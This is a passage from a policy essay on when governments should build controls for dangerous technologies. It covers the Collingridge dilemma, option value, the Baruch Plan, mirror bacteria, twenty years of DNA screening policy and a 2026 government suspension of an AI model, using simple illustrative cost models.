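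For newer designs, a government could start with a system that would do little harm if it failed. It could divide the keys for DNA screening among bodies in rival countries, pay outsiders to try to misuse the system, and publish the results. Researchers could also repeat Penney's method when a government announces a surveillance system, when it finishes building it, and if it switches the system on. If people began reading less about sensitive topics before anyone used the system, it would mean that holding a power in reserve can itself do harm.

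## Whether to act early or late

People can agree on what a control would cost and how officials might abuse it, and still disagree about when to build it. Bostrom's lead-time argument supports starting early, because a warning could come too late to build a defence in time. But a government that starts early has to choose what to build when it knows least about the danger.

### The Collingridge dilemma

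Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave this problem its best-known form, which he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). In his example, governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Whole cities depended on cars by the time the pollution was obvious.

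Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply if they turned out to be wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach has argued that managing a technology "upstream" is certainly better than regulating it once people depend on it. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog sceptical of early regulation, replies that he is basically restating the dilemma. The reply is fair, because a government that wants to act early still has to work out what to do.

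Experience has been better than the dilemma implies. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, industrial democracies have managed three types of risk fairly well:

- Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. A new factory process may be hard to understand, but its pollutants behave like any others.
- A few competent organisations run some dangerous systems, such as nuclear power stations, and build precautions into their equipment and routines.
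- Some risks come from research itself, before anyone sells or relies on a product.

The article finds that governments do worse when the way a technology causes harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad and poorly defined capability. AI has all three of these features. DNA synthesis is mostly an easier case, since the main worry is known diseases.

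Even in the easier cases, control usually comes late. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up. The article counts this as a success only if the damage builds up gradually and people can stop it in time, which may not be true of an engineered pandemic.

### Option value

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why it matters when one choice is permanent. A government that holds off on damming a wild valley can still build the dam next year, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. It should therefore build the dam only if it expects more than a small profit.

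The same reasoning applies to a technology that nobody can recall once it has spread. Suppose it would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for ten years, with a 10% chance that its spread would also do $300 billion of damage. A year of research would show whether it was dangerous. Releasing it now is worth $70 billion on average, which is $100 billion in benefits less $30 billion in expected damage. Restricting it for a year gives up $10 billion in benefits, but the government can then block the technology if the research shows that it is dangerous. The restriction is therefore worth $81 billion on average, which is a 90% chance of $90 billion. That is better than immediate release, even though immediate release is also worthwhile on average.

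But restrictions can be hard to reverse too. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it (Sandberg, *Differential Technology Development*). If there is a 20% chance that the government in the example would keep its ban after the research had cleared the technology, restriction is worth only about $65 billion, and immediate release is better. The two options are equally good when that chance is about 14%. The case for restricting early therefore depends partly on having a credible way to end the restriction.

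### When faster progress justifies slower adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman develop this argument more fully in "Regulating Transformative Technologies". They model an economy in which firms in many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster but which might cause a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether it will, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back.

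Under these assumptions, society should adopt the new technology gradually, and typically faster as time passes without a disaster. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt more slowly when the technology is improving quickly. A disaster would then do more harm, so it is more valuable to learn about the risk before too many sectors are stuck with the technology. Without regulation, firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A uniform tax across sectors helps but is generally not enough, since some sectors are riskier than others.

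The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that damage rises with productivity. That assumption is plausible for a general-purpose AI system that helps attackers as well as defenders, but much less plausible for a technology that gets safer as it improves. The basic model also assumes that people learn about the technology's risks by waiting. If they had to use the technology to learn, slow adoption would teach them less, and there would be more reason to try it early in the safest sectors. The model also leaves out rival countries that would adopt the technology anyway. It therefore supports slowing adoption when a government can, but does not address how early the government should prepare to do so.

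### Which work to do first

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should work to reduce existential risk. Most of his argument also applies to institutions. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant dangers poorly, so early work may address the wrong danger, pursue the wrong remedy, or duplicate what someone would have done anyway.

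Ord gave four reasons to start earlier. It is better to correct a bad course sooner. Skills and organisational improvements are useful for longer if people acquire them early. Some work, such as raising money or recruiting, multiplies the resources available later. Some projects also have many stages that must happen in order, which he called serial depth. He was least certain about this last reason, because the examples he knew of needed only a couple of years.

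Ord concluded that people should start by building general resources and choosing a direction, and leave most work on specific dangers until later. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific dangers done too soon would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. But he wanted some of it done early, because it shows whether a danger is real.

Ord's figures are guesses, and his advice assumed a lot of time. He relied on a survey in which experts' median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, which then seemed decades away. With less time, the difficulty of foreseeing what will be useful (nearsightedness) matters less, and the need to do some work in sequence (serial depth) matters more. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that plans should take this uncertainty seriously. A government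 that follows this advice would want preparations that are useful whether it has three years or thirty.

### A simple model of the choice

In a simple model, the choice between building early and waiting depends on four quantities. A danger appears with probability *p* each year. Keeping a capacity ready costs *c* a year, including the expected harm from abuse. If the government builds the capacity only after the danger appears, people suffer harm of *h* a year for *L* years.

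The danger takes 1/*p* years to appear on average, so a government that builds early can expect to spend *c*/*p* by then. A government that waits saves this money but suffers harm of *hL*. Ignoring discounting, building early is better if *hL* exceeds *c*/*p*.

With invented values of *c* = $2 billion, *L* = 5 years and *h* = $50 billion, the harm from waiting is $250 billion. Building early has an expected cost of $100 billion if *p* is 2%, which makes it the better choice, but $400 billion if *p* is 0.5%, which makes waiting better. The two options are equal when *p* is 0.8%, or about one such danger every 125 years. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one expects the danger within about 50 years and the other within about 200.

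Discounting makes little difference, because the choice comes up again every year and a discount rate shrinks distant costs and distant harms together. Keeping a capacity ready costs $2 billion this year and prevents expected harm of *p* times $250 billion, which is $5 billion if *p* is 2% and $1.25 billion if it is 0.5%.

Other omissions matter more:

- The capacity may not work. If it would prevent only half the harm, the break-even probability doubles to 1.6%.
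- A warning may come before the harm does. With three years' notice, a late builder leaves people exposed for only two years, and the break-even probability rises to 2%.
- The government may build the wrong thing, as Ord warns, and be exposed anyway.
- Abuse may be much more expensive than the example allows. A 0.2% yearly chance of an abuse that does $1 trillion of harm would use up the entire $2 billion.
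- Some harms are permanent. If the danger could end civilisation, no sensible figure for *h* exists, and the answer depends on how people value the future.

A government also learns little about *p* by simply waiting. Suppose it thinks 2% and 0.5% are equally likely. The average, 1.25%, is enough to justify building early. Each quiet year slightly favors the lower figure, but the average would take about 90 quiet years to fall below 0.8%. A government that wants to know the risk therefore has to study it directly.

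### An early plan that failed

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came when only the United States had them. In March 1946, advisers led by David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished a plan for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. They thought inspection alone would fail, because if countries could legally mine uranium and run enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the mines and run every dangerous plant. Any other uranium mine or enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

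Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added veto-proof penalties for violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first and, as Trager notes, would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions. The talks deadlocked, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

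This failure happened because both sides wanted the weapon and neither would go first. It had little to do with the ignorance that worried Collingridge, since everyone knew what the weapon could do after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The advisers did make one technical mistake typical of early plans, relying too much on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Within weeks, scientists had to clarify that denaturing would not be enough on its own.

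Other early bans have done better. In 1995 governments agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg quotes the Red Cross as calling this the first such ban since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets. He suggests bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body can decide and enforce. Nuclear weapons in 1946 needed such facilities but met neither of the other conditions. Few people wanted blinding lasers, and armies had other weapons.

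The Baruch Plan's failure shows that acting early is not enough, but it is only weak evidence that trying early is a mistake. The attempt required very little, and inspection later became the basis of a lasting system. In the model's terms, both the chance of success and *c* were low. A failed attempt could also do harm by hardening both sides' positions, and historians still disagree about whether Baruch's terms did that.

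### Mirror life

Mirror life is the clearest recent case of scientists asking to restrict a technology before anyone depended on it. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse of each. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In the worst case, it could infect people, animals and plants and keep spreading.

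In December 2024, 38 scientists described these dangers in *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had once hoped to make a mirror cell. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support the attempt, unless compelling new evidence showed it would be safe. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which could become medicines that last longer in the body. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells.

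The option-value argument is unusually strong for mirror bacteria. A released mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall, whereas governments could lift a ban at any time. Almost no one would lose by waiting, because mirror bacteria have no users or factories and hardly anyone is trying to make them. The danger is also easier to foresee than Collingridge would expect, because biologists already understand much about how immune systems recognise bacteria.

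The losses will grow if the restriction has to cover more research. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins, would help chemists produce mirror medicines in quantity, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Scientists disagreed in 2025 about whether to stop before that step. The restraint was also voluntary, so it depended on every capable laboratory taking part. That may be enough while the work takes a large team and many years of funding, but it will not be if better tools make the work easy. A decade's warning is therefore most useful if governments use it to write an enforceable rule.

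### Twenty years of DNA screening

American officials had about two decades' notice that DNA orders would need to be screened. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed screening every order and licensing the machines that synthesise DNA. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government set common mandatory standards for screening and make research funding conditional on using suppliers that met them. The rules of November 2026 are the first enforceable ones to impose that funding condition.

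The delay began as a deliberate choice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, explain that a government working group met in 2007 and preferred voluntary guidance. The group expected guidance to be easier to update than a law as the science changed, and guidance did not require a new regulatory body. Scientists also did not agree on how to define a dangerous sequence or how best to search for one.

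The officials had a recent example of a premature law. In 2004 Congress made synthesising the smallpox virus without permission a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus containing more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless relative that doctors use as a smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a crime, and the advisory board wanted the law repealed.

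The case for voluntary guidance was therefore reasonable in 2007, but the promised flexibility never came. The government issued its guidance in 2010 and did not finish revising it until 2023. Mehta and Hopkins count only three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, compared with 18 from 2022 to early 2026. The next attempt also stalled. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, a funding requirement was due to begin on 26 April 2025. President Trump ordered a replacement nine days later.

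Waiting gave developers time to build much better screening tools, and there is no known attack using synthetic DNA. The delay therefore seems in hindsight to have done little harm, but one lucky outcome is weak evidence about the risk, and most of the delay did not produce better knowledge. A small, permanent office could have tested tools and revised the guidance every two years, giving the government a verified standard to enforce much sooner.

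Waiting also made the problem harder to fix. A 2007 report had already identified owners of benchtop synthesizers as a possible point of control. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out that the new policy covers only newly made machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in laboratories, but does not require them to.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

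The US government acted much faster on AI, without having prepared. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Later that week Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the Trump administration about a possible way around the model's safeguards. On Friday at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes it as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that imposes export controls on a particular company.

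The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It also says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the technique it had seen exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let others judge how serious it was.

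Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government then lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its future models before release.

The episode complicates the lead-time argument. When one company runs a model on its own servers, a government can shut it down within hours, so *L* is close to zero. But the government lacked a precise and lawful way to do it. Export law deals with who receives a technology and where, so officials restricted foreigners even though they were worried about hackers of any nationality. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls export controls a blunt tool and says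 it is unclear what counts as an export when people use a model over the internet. The ban also cut off allied governments, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). A power to suspend only the hacking functions, or only the accounts that misused them, would have avoided most of this disruption.

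The improvised measure also had lasting effects. In an executive order of 2 June, the administration had promised not to create mandatory licensing, which Just Security argues would have required a statute. Yet on 26 June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it released the model broadly only after officials approved this in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result licensing in all but name. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) which models it covered and who had seen it. Waiting for a crisis still led to a new government power, and one without published rules.

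Not every restriction can be imposed this quickly. A letter could not have withdrawn an open-weight model, or created DNA screening or a registry of chips.

### What to build before the evidence is in

A government can also build part of what it needs in advance. Suppose it spends $200 million a year, a tenth of the amount in the earlier example, on groundwork such as tested tools and draft rules. It still has to build the rest after the danger appears, but this takes three years instead of five. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

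| | If *p* = 2% | If *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything early | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| Do the groundwork early and the rest late | $160 billion | $190 billion |
| Wait | $250 billion | $250 billion |

Groundwork is never the worst choice here, and it is the best one if the danger is unlikely. It is worth doing as long as the danger's yearly probability is at least 0.2%. This assumes that cheap groundwork saves two years, which seems realistic when most of the delay comes from writing standards and laws, as it did with DNA screening. It is less realistic for chip locks, where most of the delay comes from waiting for new hardware to replace old.

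Three kinds of groundwork usually sacrifice so little wealth or freedom that they can start early. Building tools is the safest, because a screening program or a way to verify what chips are doing restricts nobody until someone requires its use. Testing these tools also shows whether the control would work, and Ord favours this kind of early research.

Standards take longer to develop than it seems because the steps must happen in order. Experts have to agree on what counts as dangerous, then write tests, then certify products before a law can require certified products. A standard can also favour large companies or become outdated, so it needs regular revision. NTI notes that the new DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years.

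The third kind, legal authority with a trigger, is the riskiest because officials may abuse it or interpret the trigger too broadly. But the events of June 2026 suggest that officials will find some authority in a crisis anyway. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict an AI model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law. A good trigger would be a finding that an outside tester could check.

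Governments should wait for stronger evidence before imposing measures that are a heavy burden from the first day, such as bans on products people already use, licences for ordinary research, and monitoring of the general public. They should also hold off on buying expensive equipment for a single speculative danger, since it may be the wrong kind. A ban on mirror bacteria is an exception, because it burdens almost nobody and a mistake could be permanent.

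### What would show when to start

Governments could measure *L* with exercises. Officials would receive a realistic but fictional warning, and observers would record how long the officials took to find the legal authority, the staff and the tools. Repeating the exercise after a year of groundwork would show how much time the groundwork had saved.

Knowing how long past warnings lasted would also help. Researchers could take a broad sample of dangerous technologies and record when experts first recognised each danger and when a small group could first have caused it. Poliovirus is an example of a long warning. Scientists showed in 1981 that a DNA copy of its genome could produce live virus, 21 years before anyone built the virus from scratch. If most warnings lasted a decade or more, governments could do the groundwork and leave the rest until later. If a substantial share lasted less than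 two years, that would strongly favour building full capacity in advance.

The probability *p* is much harder to estimate, since the worst dangers have no track record. But a government only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even point, and careful estimates of *c*, *L* and *h* would show where that point lies. If it were one danger every thousand years, even most sceptics would probably build early. If it were one every ten years, only people who expected a catastrophe soon would want to.
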